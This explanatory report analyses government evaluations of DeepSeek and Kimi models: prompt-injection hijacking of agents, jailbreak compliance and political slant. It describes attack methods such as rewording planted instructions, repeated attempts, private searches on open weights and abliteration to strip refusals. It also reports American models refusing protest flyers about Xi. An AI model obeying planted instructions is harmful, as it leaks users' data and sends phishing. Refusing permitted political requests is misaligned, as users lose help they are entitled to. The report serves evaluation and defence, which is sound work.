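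CAISI released the modified framework publicly as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. According to its official record, which still uses CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, staff also removed some low-quality tasks, and ETH Zurich's version has since incorporated the new data-theft tasks. Publishing the tests lets outsiders check the work and developers find weaknesses before release. It also lets developers train their models on the published attacks, which could lower a model's hijacking score without making it much safer against new attacks.

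The new attacks resemble the ones in the DeepSeek evaluation. NIST reported that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login credentials.

### Why adapting and trying again help the attacker

In January, CAISI's new attacks raised the hijacking success rate against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The old attacks had worked much more often on the earlier version. Anthropic's upgrade therefore improved the model's resistance, but mostly to known attacks, which developers can read once they are published.

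An attacker with access to the model can improve on an old attack by rewording the planted instruction and testing it on the agent until they find a wording that works. The attack success rate then reflects the best wording found, so further attempts can raise it but not lower it. Open weights make this search easier because the attacker can run the model privately, with no provider to notice thousands of suspicious attempts or close the account.

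A tester who copies this process could mistake luck for a better attack. If 31 attacks are each tried on 20 scenarios, and each has a true success rate of 10%, the best of them will score 25% or more by chance about three times out of four. CAISI guarded against this in January by using held-back tasks, on which a lucky attack would have fallen back to its true rate. The 81% is therefore not simply the best score from a long search.

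CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a newer Chinese open-weight model, describes a more systematic hijacking test. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and place to plant the attack (an email, a calendar event or a document), then tested it on fresh scenarios. It also used a program that searched for new attacks tailored to each model.

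NIST's summary of the DeepSeek test doesn't explain how far CAISI adapted its attacks to each model. If CAISI used only attacks that were already public, GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have resisted them partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had prepared for them. A determined attacker might then succeed considerably more often against the American models than CAISI did, and the true gap could be smaller than 12 to 1.

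Repeated attempts raise the rate for a different reason. A language model usually samples its words at random to some degree, so an agent that ignores a planted instruction today may follow the same one tomorrow. One simple pattern would produce both of CAISI's January averages, 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If a fifth of the scenarios never work and the rest work 71% of the time on each attempt, the expected rate for one attempt is

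0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 57%,

while after 25 attempts nearly all of the workable scenarios have succeeded at least once, which gives 80%. Other patterns would fit too, but the example shows why a single attempt can understate the danger. An attacker can send 25 emails for almost nothing, although the user may become suspicious of the tenth.

### The hijacking results

The available rates for particular attacks cover different DeepSeek models. Ticong reported the result for two-factor codes (the one-time numbers people enter to confirm a login), Daily Security Review reported the result for phishing, and the average comes from NIST.

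| Attack | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% for the best American model |
| Steal two-factor codes | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| All attacks, on average | R1-0528 | 12 times the American rate | Rate missing from NIST's summary |

For malware, both press accounts describe a large gap but give no percentages. The frontier models in CAISI's comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a closer match in that it is open-weight, like the DeepSeek models, but CAISI said only that it was at least as robust as all of them.

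Dividing V3.1's 48% by 12 doesn't give the American models' failure rate, because the 48% is V3.1's rate for one attack and the 12 is R1-0528's ratio for all of them. The ratio does set an upper limit on the American rate. R1-0528 can't have followed more than 100% of the planted instructions, so the American average was at most 100/12, or about 8.3%. It was probably well below that, given the 4% and 0% in the table. If it was between 1% and 4%, R1-0528 followed between 12% and 48% of the instructions. This estimate is rough, but it is more useful than the ratio alone to a company choosing a model, because an agent hijacked 48% of the time might need quite different precautions from one hijacked 12% of the time.

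The ratio also varied between attacks. For two-factor codes, the rates were 37% and 4%, a ratio of about 9, or between 8 and 11 allowing for rounding. Ticong attributes the 37% to "DeepSeek R1", which could mean the original January model or R1-0528. For phishing, there is no ratio to calculate because the best American model's rate was zero. If CAISI measured that zero over 50 attempts, the true rate could still be almost 6%, by the same calculation that put a lower bound on R1's rate in Cisco's test.

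Ticong also writes that R1 "tried to" send out the codes, which may not mean it succeeded. A rate that counts attempts will be higher than one that counts completed thefts. In its 2026 hijacking test, CAISI recorded whether an agent had partially or fully completed the malicious task. An agent that looks up a two-factor code and then sends it to a mistyped address has failed to complete the theft, but the user should still worry about it.

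Absolute rates show the practical difference better than the ratio does. If an attacker sent the same email to 1,000 companies whose agents had access to two-factor codes, then at the reported rates about 370 of the agents would try to send out the codes if they ran on R1, compared with about 40 if they ran on the American models. Choosing an American model would prevent most of these attempts, but the remaining 40 or so would still be a serious problem for the companies affected.

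If the attacker can keep trying against the same company, the American advantage shrinks. The next table uses the same two rates and treats every attempt as independent:

| Attempts | R1, at 37% each | American models, at 4% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |

The January research showed that attempts aren't independent, so the rates after 25 attempts are probably too high for both. But repeated attempts do raise the success rate, so a model that resists most attacks protects well against an attacker who tries once and considerably less well against one who keeps trying.

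DeepSeek released its newest model, V3.1, almost three months after R1-0528 and promoted it for agent work, but NIST ranked R1-0528 as the most secure of the three. Businesses that upgraded to V3.1 for its better tool use may therefore have made their agents easier to hijack. A hijacker can also do more with an agent that is better at using tools.

The January research shows that American models had the same weakness not long before. V3.1's rate for phishing was 48%, while the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 averaged 57%. The two results aren't directly comparable because CAISI designed the January attacks to beat Claude, but they suggest that hijacking isn't a specifically Chinese problem. CAISI's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek was well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in September 2025, which CAISI also drew in a later post.

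The attacks also differ in how much harm they do, and an average over all of them doesn't weight them by harm. A phishing email from a hijacked agent comes from the user's real address, goes to people who expect to hear from the user and can mention a real meeting from the user's calendar, so recipients have much less reason to be suspicious than with ordinary phishing. A stolen two-factor code soon expires and usually works only if the attacker already has the password. In the January research, CAISI singled out running a malicious program as both likely to succeed and very damaging.

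### The jailbreak test

CAISI found that the DeepSeek models helped with most of the test requests when it used a well-known jailbreak. The requests, which NIST describes as "overtly malicious", covered subjects including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime.

Refusal tests are easier to interpret when the requests state a malicious purpose. A request for a program that scans a network for weak points could come from a criminal or from a company's own security staff, so a model that helps hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. If the user says they want to break into a hospital's network, the request is clearly malicious. To avoid this ambiguity, CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each of the 30 cyber requests in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The requests covered tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), sabotage and getting past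 a network's defences. However, a competent criminal would leave the purpose out. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but never refused when CAISI gave it practical exploit-writing tasks without a malicious explanation.

NIST describes the attack as "a common jailbreaking technique", and Ticong writes of public jailbreak prompts. CAISI therefore appears to have used an existing technique rather than searching for a new jailbreak for each request. In one way, that makes R1-0528's 94% more worrying than Cisco's 100% for R1, because Cisco's program kept rewriting each request until something worked, while CAISI got almost the same result with a technique that anyone could copy from the internet. The comparison is loose because the models, requests and graders all differed.

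The American models' 8% result means less because the test used a well-known jailbreak, which OpenAI and Anthropic had every chance to prepare for. It shows that the models had good protection against this technique, but not how they would do against a skilled person with a week to spare. By 2026 CAISI was trying 30 public jailbreaks and choosing the most effective for each model, which makes the comparison fairer when models have different weak points and the test harder for all of them.

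Ticong gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range. The range may cover only R1 and V3.1, since R1-0528 did best of the three DeepSeek models, but Ticong doesn't say whether it runs across models or across kinds of request. Every reported DeepSeek rate is at least 94%, and every reported American rate is at most 12%.

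A small sample is enough to show a gap that wide. With only 30 requests, 28 successes would put the true rate between about 79% and 98%, and 3 successes would put it between about 3% and 26%, so the two ranges would still be more than 50 points apart. Ranking the DeepSeek models against each other would take a larger sample, because a difference between 94% and 97% could easily be due to chance.

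NIST writes that R1-0528 "responded to" 94% of the requests, which doesn't show how good the responses were. Ticong describes them as detailed, and mentions phishing and steps for making malware. In the 2026 assessment, CAISI used other language models to judge whether an answer fully complied, and separately counted how many relevant details it contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a model can comply and still give little help. Some jailbreaks ask for a strange format or put the request inside a long piece of fiction, which may reduce the model's attention to the chemistry or the code.

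DeepSeek's weaker abilities also limit the damage somewhat. Ticong reports that V3.1 solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74%, so a criminal who jailbreaks V3.1 gets a worse assistant than one who jailbreaks GPT-5. But jailbreaking V3.1 would work nearly every time, and writing phishing emails doesn't require advanced hacking skills.

NIST's summary doesn't say how often R1-0528 answered the same requests without the jailbreak, which would help explain the failure. If it already answered 90% of them, the jailbreak had almost no effect, and DeepSeek had barely trained the model to refuse. If it answered 5%, DeepSeek had trained it to refuse, but a familiar jailbreak defeated that training. The difference matters to a business because ordinary users could get malware by asking for it in the first case, but would have to know about the jailbreak in the second.

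CAISI's 94% measures how often the model helps with an openly malicious request when the user applies a common jailbreak, not how often it complies in general. Cisco's November result for V3.1 was an 18% success rate with single prompts. According to NIST, V3.1 was no more secure than R1-0528, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the jailbreak and the grading.

### What CAISI's set-up leaves out

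All the hijackings happened in a simulation, and a real workplace could be harder or easier to attack. A company might require a human to approve every email that an agent sends outside the organisation, or might not let the agent run downloaded programs. Either precaution would stop some attacks even if the model followed the planted instruction. But a real attacker can spend months on one target and learn which suppliers it uses and how its managers write. The rates therefore describe how the model behaves once it has read a malicious instruction, and can't be used to forecast how many companies will have their data stolen. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested.

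The results for DeepSeek also apply only to the weights. Ticong writes that CAISI tested the models on "locally run weights" rather than through the developers' own services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released those models' weights. In the 2026 assessment, CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own cloud-based servers, using weights downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 2025 evaluation presumably worked in much the same way.

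CAISI warned in 2026 that testing through a Chinese developer's own service could give different results, especially for security. CAISI's test would miss any system-level safeguards that DeepSeek runs, so the 94% figure is a poor guide to how well the same jailbreak would work in DeepSeek's app. It is a much better guide for a hospital or bank that installs the weights on its own computers. Whether the comparison with the American models was fair is a separate question, because those models had filters.

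The same weights can behave differently on different machines because whoever runs a model chooses settings such as how randomly it picks its words, how long it may reason and whether to compress the weights to save memory. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and then reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. This can catch a broken installation, but it is weaker evidence that the model refuses requests as it would elsewhere, since the reproduced scores were for science and mathematics questions.

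CAISI attacked the models only through text. In the 2026 assessment, it treats such results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model, since people can also alter the weights. One method, abliteration, suppresses the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Someone with the skill to do this could also remove the refusals from gpt-oss.

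## How often did DeepSeek models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives?

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation also tested what DeepSeek's models say about China without adversarial prompts. NIST reported that they "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American reference models. The rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference was larger in Chinese but still much smaller than in the jailbreak test.

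### How CAISI scored an answer

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. In a free-response test, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but someone has to read each answer and decide what it claims.

In its Kimi evaluation that December, CAISI defined the CCP alignment score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question from the set. It also mentioned a dataset of "questions and narrative flags", so each question presumably comes with a list of talking points to look for. If question i has mᵢ talking points on its list and the answer agrees with aᵢ of them, the score over N questions is

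score = (a₁/m₁ + a₂/m₂ + … + a_N/m_N) / N.

This example of how the scoring would work is invented, because NIST's summary has no sample question. Suppose the question is "Why do other governments criticise China's policy in Xinjiang?" and the list has four talking points: the camps were voluntary training centres, reports of forced labour are foreign inventions, everyone in the region supports the policy, and the critics want to break up China.

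| Answer | Talking points it agrees with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the detention of Uyghurs and reports the Chinese government's denial | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Describes Xinjiang's economic growth and never mentions the camps | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Says the camps were voluntary and the reports of forced labour invented | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Even simple answers need careful grading. "The Chinese government says the camps were training centres" is true, but without the attribution it is propaganda. A grader that looks only for familiar phrases would mark both versions as agreement.

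NIST's summary doesn't identify who wrote the questions and talking points, or whether people or a language model graded the answers. It mentions that CAISI built private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, and this may be one of them. Who wrote the talking points matters because some of the party's favourites are true. For example, Chinese officials often point out that hundreds of millions of people in China have escaped poverty, which few economists dispute. If that were on the list, an accurate answer would raise the model's score for repeating party narratives. NIST's phrase "inaccurate and misleading" suggests that CAISI left out such claims. But people can reasonably disagree about what is misleading, and here an American government body had to judge a rival government's claims.

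### Four times a small number

CAISI's percentages count talking points, but press accounts described the results in terms of responses. Ticong wrote of 5% of "responses", and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported four times as many misleading responses. If every question had ten talking points, a score of 10% could mean that every answer contained one of them, or that one answer in ten contained all ten and the rest contained none. V3.1's score of 12% in Chinese therefore doesn't mean that 88% of its Chinese answers were free of propaganda.

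Ticong's rates are second-hand, but they are consistent with NIST's ratio. V3.1's average for the two languages is 8.5%, four times the American average of 2.1%. This doesn't confirm NIST's ratio, which also covers R1 and R1-0528. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so including it probably raised the DeepSeek average. V3.1's 12% in Chinese is four to six times the American rate, but its 5% in English is only about twice the American rate. By Ticong's rates, "four times" therefore overstates the difference for someone who uses V3.1 only in English.

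The last column of the table gives the ratio between how often the American models avoided the bad outcome and how often DeepSeek's models did. This ratio makes the result on Chinese Communist Party narratives look more similar to the jailbreak result than it is.

| Test | DeepSeek's rate | American rate | Ratio of bad outcomes | Gap in points | Ratio of good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common jailbreak (R1-0528) | 94% | 8% | 12 | 86 | 15 |
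| Narratives in Chinese (V3.1) | 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 | 1.1 |
| Narratives in English (V3.1) | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7–2.5 | 2–3 | 1.0 |

The jailbreak gap is very large whether bad or good outcomes are counted. The narrative gap looks large only when bad outcomes are counted, because both rates are small. As with Enkrypt AI's ratios, a small change in the lower rate also changes the ratio a lot. If the American models' rate in Chinese were 3% instead of 2%, the ratio would fall from 6 to 4.

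The sample was large enough to show a difference between V3.1 and American models in Chinese, but perhaps not in English. If each of the 190 questions is treated as pass-or-fail, the 95% range for V3.1 is about 8% to 17% in Chinese and 3% to 9% in English, compared with about 1% to 7% for an American model at 3%. The real ranges are probably somewhat narrower because the score averages fractions, but the English results would still be hard to tell apart.

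Even a small gap can matter, because users can encounter propaganda when they ask an honest question and have no reason to suspect the answer. A jailbreak, by contrast, requires a user who wants something forbidden.

The score also depends heavily on the question set. For the Kimi evaluation, CAISI added questions and talking points, and R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking each agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese. CAISI warned against comparing those scores with the September ones. Neither question set shows how often a model produces propaganda in ordinary use, because CAISI chose subjects on which the party has a strong position.

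R1-0528 had the best security results of the three DeepSeek models, so a model can become both more secure and more slanted. The China Media Project, a non-profit group that studies Chinese media, also found R1-0528 more slanted than the original R1. According to its *China's Global AI Firewall*, earlier versions sometimes recited stock official phrases but tried to give answers as deep as ChatGPT's where possible, while R1-0528 used slogans much more readily.

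### Refusing, omitting and asserting

A model can keep a user from learning about the camps in Xinjiang by refusing to answer, leaving them out of its answer, or denying that they existed. Under CAISI's published definition, only denial raises the score, so a model that refused every question would score 0%. This makes it confusing that CAISI describes models with high scores as "censored". CAISI may have dealt with refusals separately, but the definition doesn't mention them.

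Chinese regulation encourages all three behaviours. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in China. The company must also submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model give an incomplete answer. The regulator's 2023 rules also forbid answers that harm "the image of the state". Sample test questions from a standards committee under the regulator treat promoting democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. A developer can satisfy some of these demands with filters, but it also has good reason to train the model to give acceptable answers.

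Colville and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from "guidance", in which officials or a model choose and arrange the information people receive. They divide the results into hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda uses slogans and blunt statements of the official position, so it is fairly easy to spot. Soft propaganda plays down criticism or presents it as biased. When they asked DeepSeek how to support anonymous groups in cross-border protests, it refused. When they left out the word "anonymous", it gave a few suggestions and told the protesters to obey local laws and "respect public order". Breaking local laws and disturbing public order are common grounds for detaining protesters in China.

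CAISI's method is better suited to hard propaganda. When Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi K2 Thinking for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it put a tour friendly to the Chinese government at the top of its list in six separate attempts. Each statement in such an answer can be accurate, so a grader with a list of false claims would find nothing to mark.

CAISI's questions also concern only China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found that DeepSeek switched to party messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics in other countries' politics. The rate was lower in English than in other languages. A quarter is much more than V3.1's 5% or 12%, but the two results don't conflict because CEIAS counted answers and CAISI counted talking points.

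### The downloaded weights and DeepSeek's app

CAISI tested DeepSeek's downloaded weights without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so Ticong reasonably concludes that the slant is in the model itself.

The China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) also supports this conclusion. Researchers questioned R1 in DeepSeek's app and on Hugging Face's servers. R1 was too big for their own computers, so there they used versions of a smaller model that other developers had tried to uncensor. They found signs of guidance in all three settings, but differences between the settings could come from the models as well as from the filters.

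The app could score better or worse than the weights on CAISI's measure. If a filter replaces a false answer about Xinjiang with a refusal, the alignment score falls even though the user still learns nothing. The score doesn't change when the filter blocks an accurate answer, even though the user is worse off.

Colville and colleagues compared downloaded and hosted versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloaded version, without internet access, stayed close to official Chinese positions on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web, and on some of these subjects it gave balanced answers that cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began an answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Web search probably made the answers more balanced, and a separate filter probably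 cut some of them off. DeepSeek's app may work somewhat differently, but the comparison shows that an app test is poor evidence about the model's weights.

### NewsGuard's audits and a reply in Korean

In January 2025, NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false claims in the news, first audited DeepSeek's chatbot, using ten false claims. The chatbot repeated the false claim 30% of the time and gave no useful answer 53% of the time. NewsGuard added these together for an 83% "fail rate", but most of those failures were non-answers, which did not spread the false claims. Other chatbots also did badly, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek chatbot fails fact checking test just like other chatbots*.

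The second audit was more relevant to party narratives. Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025) tested the chatbot on 15 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each of Chinese, Russian and Iranian origin, and found that it advanced the Chinese government's position 60% of the time. This is far above CAISI's rates, but the prompts used known disinformation, while CAISI asked open questions. The sample is also small. If 60% means nine claims out of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%. Asking about each claim several times would narrow that interval only a little, since a model is likely to treat the same claim similarly each time.

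An answer can also count as advancing Beijing's position without stating a falsehood. When asked about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, the chatbot praised China's objectivity and declined to discuss the event until there was conclusive proof. The refusal read like a Chinese foreign ministry statement, but it made no false claim about Bucha, so CAISI's method might well have given it no points.

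A researcher writing for the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, objected that R1 could also criticise Beijing. On 25 January 2025, the researcher asked R1 in Korean whether China's socialist system could collapse and become democratic. R1 listed factors that might lead to this, but concluded that democratisation was impossible. The researcher also asked whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator. R1 acknowledged authoritarian policies and added that the Chinese people supported him.

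The researcher then moved gradually from Hong Kong to Taiwan to the Communist Party's problems, and finally asked how China suppresses the Uyghurs. R1 described re-education camps, surveillance, forced labour and the separation of families, and called the repression racist. When the researcher told R1 to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior", it gave a detailed list. The post presents this as a challenge to NewsGuard's finding that DeepSeek spreads Chinese government propaganda.

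The conversation shows that R1 could describe the abuses, so DeepSeek had not removed that knowledge from the model. It doesn't refute NewsGuard, because R1's first answers, before the researcher began steering it, largely reached conclusions the party would favor. The last questions also assumed what R1 was meant to confirm, and language models tend to go along with a user's assumptions. One conversation in Korean with one user can't establish a rate. The two tests are consistent if R1 usually started from the official position and moved away from it when pressed. The starting position matters more for most users, since few people question a chatbot for eight turns before believing it.

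### Can developers train the slant out?

Colville and colleagues found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. They tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and products others had built on them, and found none completely free of guidance. Developers' "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek answered forbidden questions but still gave guided answers.

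The testers' most striking example is NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that the Malaysian company Zetrix built on DeepSeek's V3. Asked in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When the testers wrote "it's" instead of "its", NurAI claimed that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Zetrix's additional training seems to have changed the model's answers to familiar wordings, but a small change in wording could still produce the old answer. A developer who tested only correctly spelled questions could easily miss this.

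The study is qualitative, and the researchers asked each question only three times. "Completely free" is a demanding standard, because a model fails it with one slanted answer. The researchers did not report asking American models the full set of political questions, and some of those models might have failed too. The Swedish funder works against foreign influence campaigns, but the researchers take responsibility for the conclusions, and others can check specific examples such as NurAI's apostrophe.

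*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a much more optimistic finding from CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised AI models. CTGT had trained a smaller "student" model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked the same question about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student wrote that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

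CTGT tested this with 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt about China with a similar one that did not mention it. This is a good design because a model that refuses both prompts is probably just cautious, while one that refuses only the prompt about China is treating China as a special case. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the student escaped the censorship.

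The experiment does not fully support the headline claim that censorship can be "undone." CTGT trained another model on DeepSeek's output, rather than changing DeepSeek's weights, and tested whether the new model had picked up DeepSeek's political slant. CTGT built the new model for financial work, and if most of the training material concerned options pricing, it may have contained little propaganda to copy. Zetrix instead started with a Chinese model and tried to change it. A bank might therefore be able to train a model on DeepSeek's output without reproducing its political slant, while a company that adapts the weights should expect some slant to remain.

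CTGT has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that regulated companies were "stuck in paralysis" over using Chinese ones. CTGT's current products don't use Chinese models, but evidence that distillation makes those models politically safe could bring it new business. An independent group would need to repeat the test with other pairs of models before a company could rely on the result.

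### American models and other countries' speech laws

Non-Chinese models also handle criticism of Beijing differently. In 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body Meta created to review its decisions about online speech, tested ten commercial models from DeepSeek and five American companies. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Board asked the models for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and five freer ones. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where Chinese and Thai speech laws don't apply.

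Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and one of its refusals included the explanation that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Osmonbekov gives no separate refusal rate for DeepSeek, so the published averages can't show whether DeepSeek refused more often than the American models.

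The Board counted refusals, while CAISI counted agreement with talking points, so both results can be right. Claude could refuse every request for a flyer about Xi and still score 0% on CAISI's measure. American models may seldom repeat the party's claims but still be reluctant to help someone protest against its leader.

Osmonbekov also describes a study in *Nature* that suggests how party narratives can enter American models without anyone intending it. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents containing state-coordinated media in a public training dataset. After they trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of scripted state news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's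 leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference between the languages.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Model Audit*, which compared models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that every commercial model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer more than half the time in Chinese and in Russian. They blamed the chatbots' reliance on poorer sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages.

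V3.1's higher rate in Chinese (12%, compared with 5% in English) may therefore come partly from the Chinese text it was trained on, as well as from training to satisfy the regulator. But the American models were also trained on Chinese state media, and their answers agreed with only 2% to 3% of the talking points in CAISI's test, so a more favourable tone in Chinese evidently doesn't have to lead to many false claims.

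## What did the US government test in Kimi, and what did it leave out?

In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking's capabilities, agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and popularity. The evaluation, published on 12 December, contains no jailbreak or hijacking results, so it doesn't show whether K2 Thinking has the same security problems as DeepSeek's models. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the newer Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. K3 was well behind the best American models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

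### K2 Thinking's capabilities

CAISI used eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The two cyber benchmarks measure how well a model attacks other systems. They don't test whether the model can resist attacks on itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
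| CVE-Bench | Exploiting flaws in web applications | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge, several languages | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
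| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. The average gain of 4.3 points fits that description, but the gains were very uneven. K2 Thinking solved over a third more tasks than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, which is hard to call modest, but did no better on Cybench. CAISI's wording is also confusing because it applied the phrase "in particular" to cyber and mathematics, where K2 Thinking made its largest gains. It may have meant that most of the improvement was in those areas.

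Some of the smaller gains could be luck. According to CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, SMT 2025 has 58 problems and OTIS-AIME has 30, so K2 Thinking's lead of about 7 points on each amounts to about four problems on SMT and two on OTIS-AIME. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified had 489 problems in 2026, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead of 1.4 points means very little.

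The 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified is also hard to compare with scores published elsewhere. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) warned that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, runs them with different software and sets a different limit on how much text they may process.

CAISI also wrote that K2 Thinking had moved the open-weight frontier forward. The model scored highest among the open-weight models compared on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, where OpenAI's gpt-oss, released months earlier, solved 49.5% against K2 Thinking's 40.0%. The two models effectively tied when averaged across the two cyber benchmarks, with 45.9% for gpt-oss and 45.3% for K2 Thinking. These results support calling K2 Thinking the best all-round open-weight model of the five that CAISI compared,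 but not the best at hacking.

Those five were K2 Thinking, gpt-oss and three DeepSeek models, the newest of which was from August. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the description the company published with the weights, compared the model with the later DeepSeek-V3.2. But a wider ranking supports the general claim. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the model first among open models and second overall, behind GPT-5.

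CAISI found that K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4, which it called "older models", on agentic cyber and software engineering tasks. K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. An overall rank such as second in the world therefore depends on how much weight a tester gives each subject.

### Talking points in four languages

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish and Arabic as well as English and Chinese, the two languages of its September test. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The low scores in Spanish and Arabic are evidence that the heavy slant is mostly confined to Chinese. It would still matter to a company in Taiwan or Singapore whose customers write in Chinese.

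It is tempting to set these scores beside the 12% in Chinese and 5% in English that Ticong reported for DeepSeek's V3.1, and to conclude that Kimi is twice as slanted in Chinese. As CAISI warned, the expanded question set rules this out, because new questions can change the average a great deal. Suppose a model scores 12% on the original 190 questions, and CAISI adds 100 questions on which the model agrees with half of the talking points. The new score is

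(190 × 12% + 100 × 50%) / 290 ≈ 25%,

although the model hasn't changed. The 100 questions are invented, but they show how an expanded test could produce the whole difference. The 7% in English has the same problem. The right baseline for it is GPT-5's score on the expanded questions, which CAISI plotted in the same chart, and not the 2% to 3% reported for American models in September.

Comparisons within the December test don't have this problem, so R1-0528's similar score means the two developers' models were about equally slanted in Chinese.

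### Downloads

A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that it had not been widely adopted. Its size may be part of the reason, since a trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware, while the smaller version of gpt-oss has about 20 billion parameters. Size is unlikely to explain the gap with R1, which is also too large for most people's computers. R1 had the advantage of weeks of front-page news.

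Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A cloud company may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every night. The figure also leaves out everyone who uses Kimi through Moonshot's own website.

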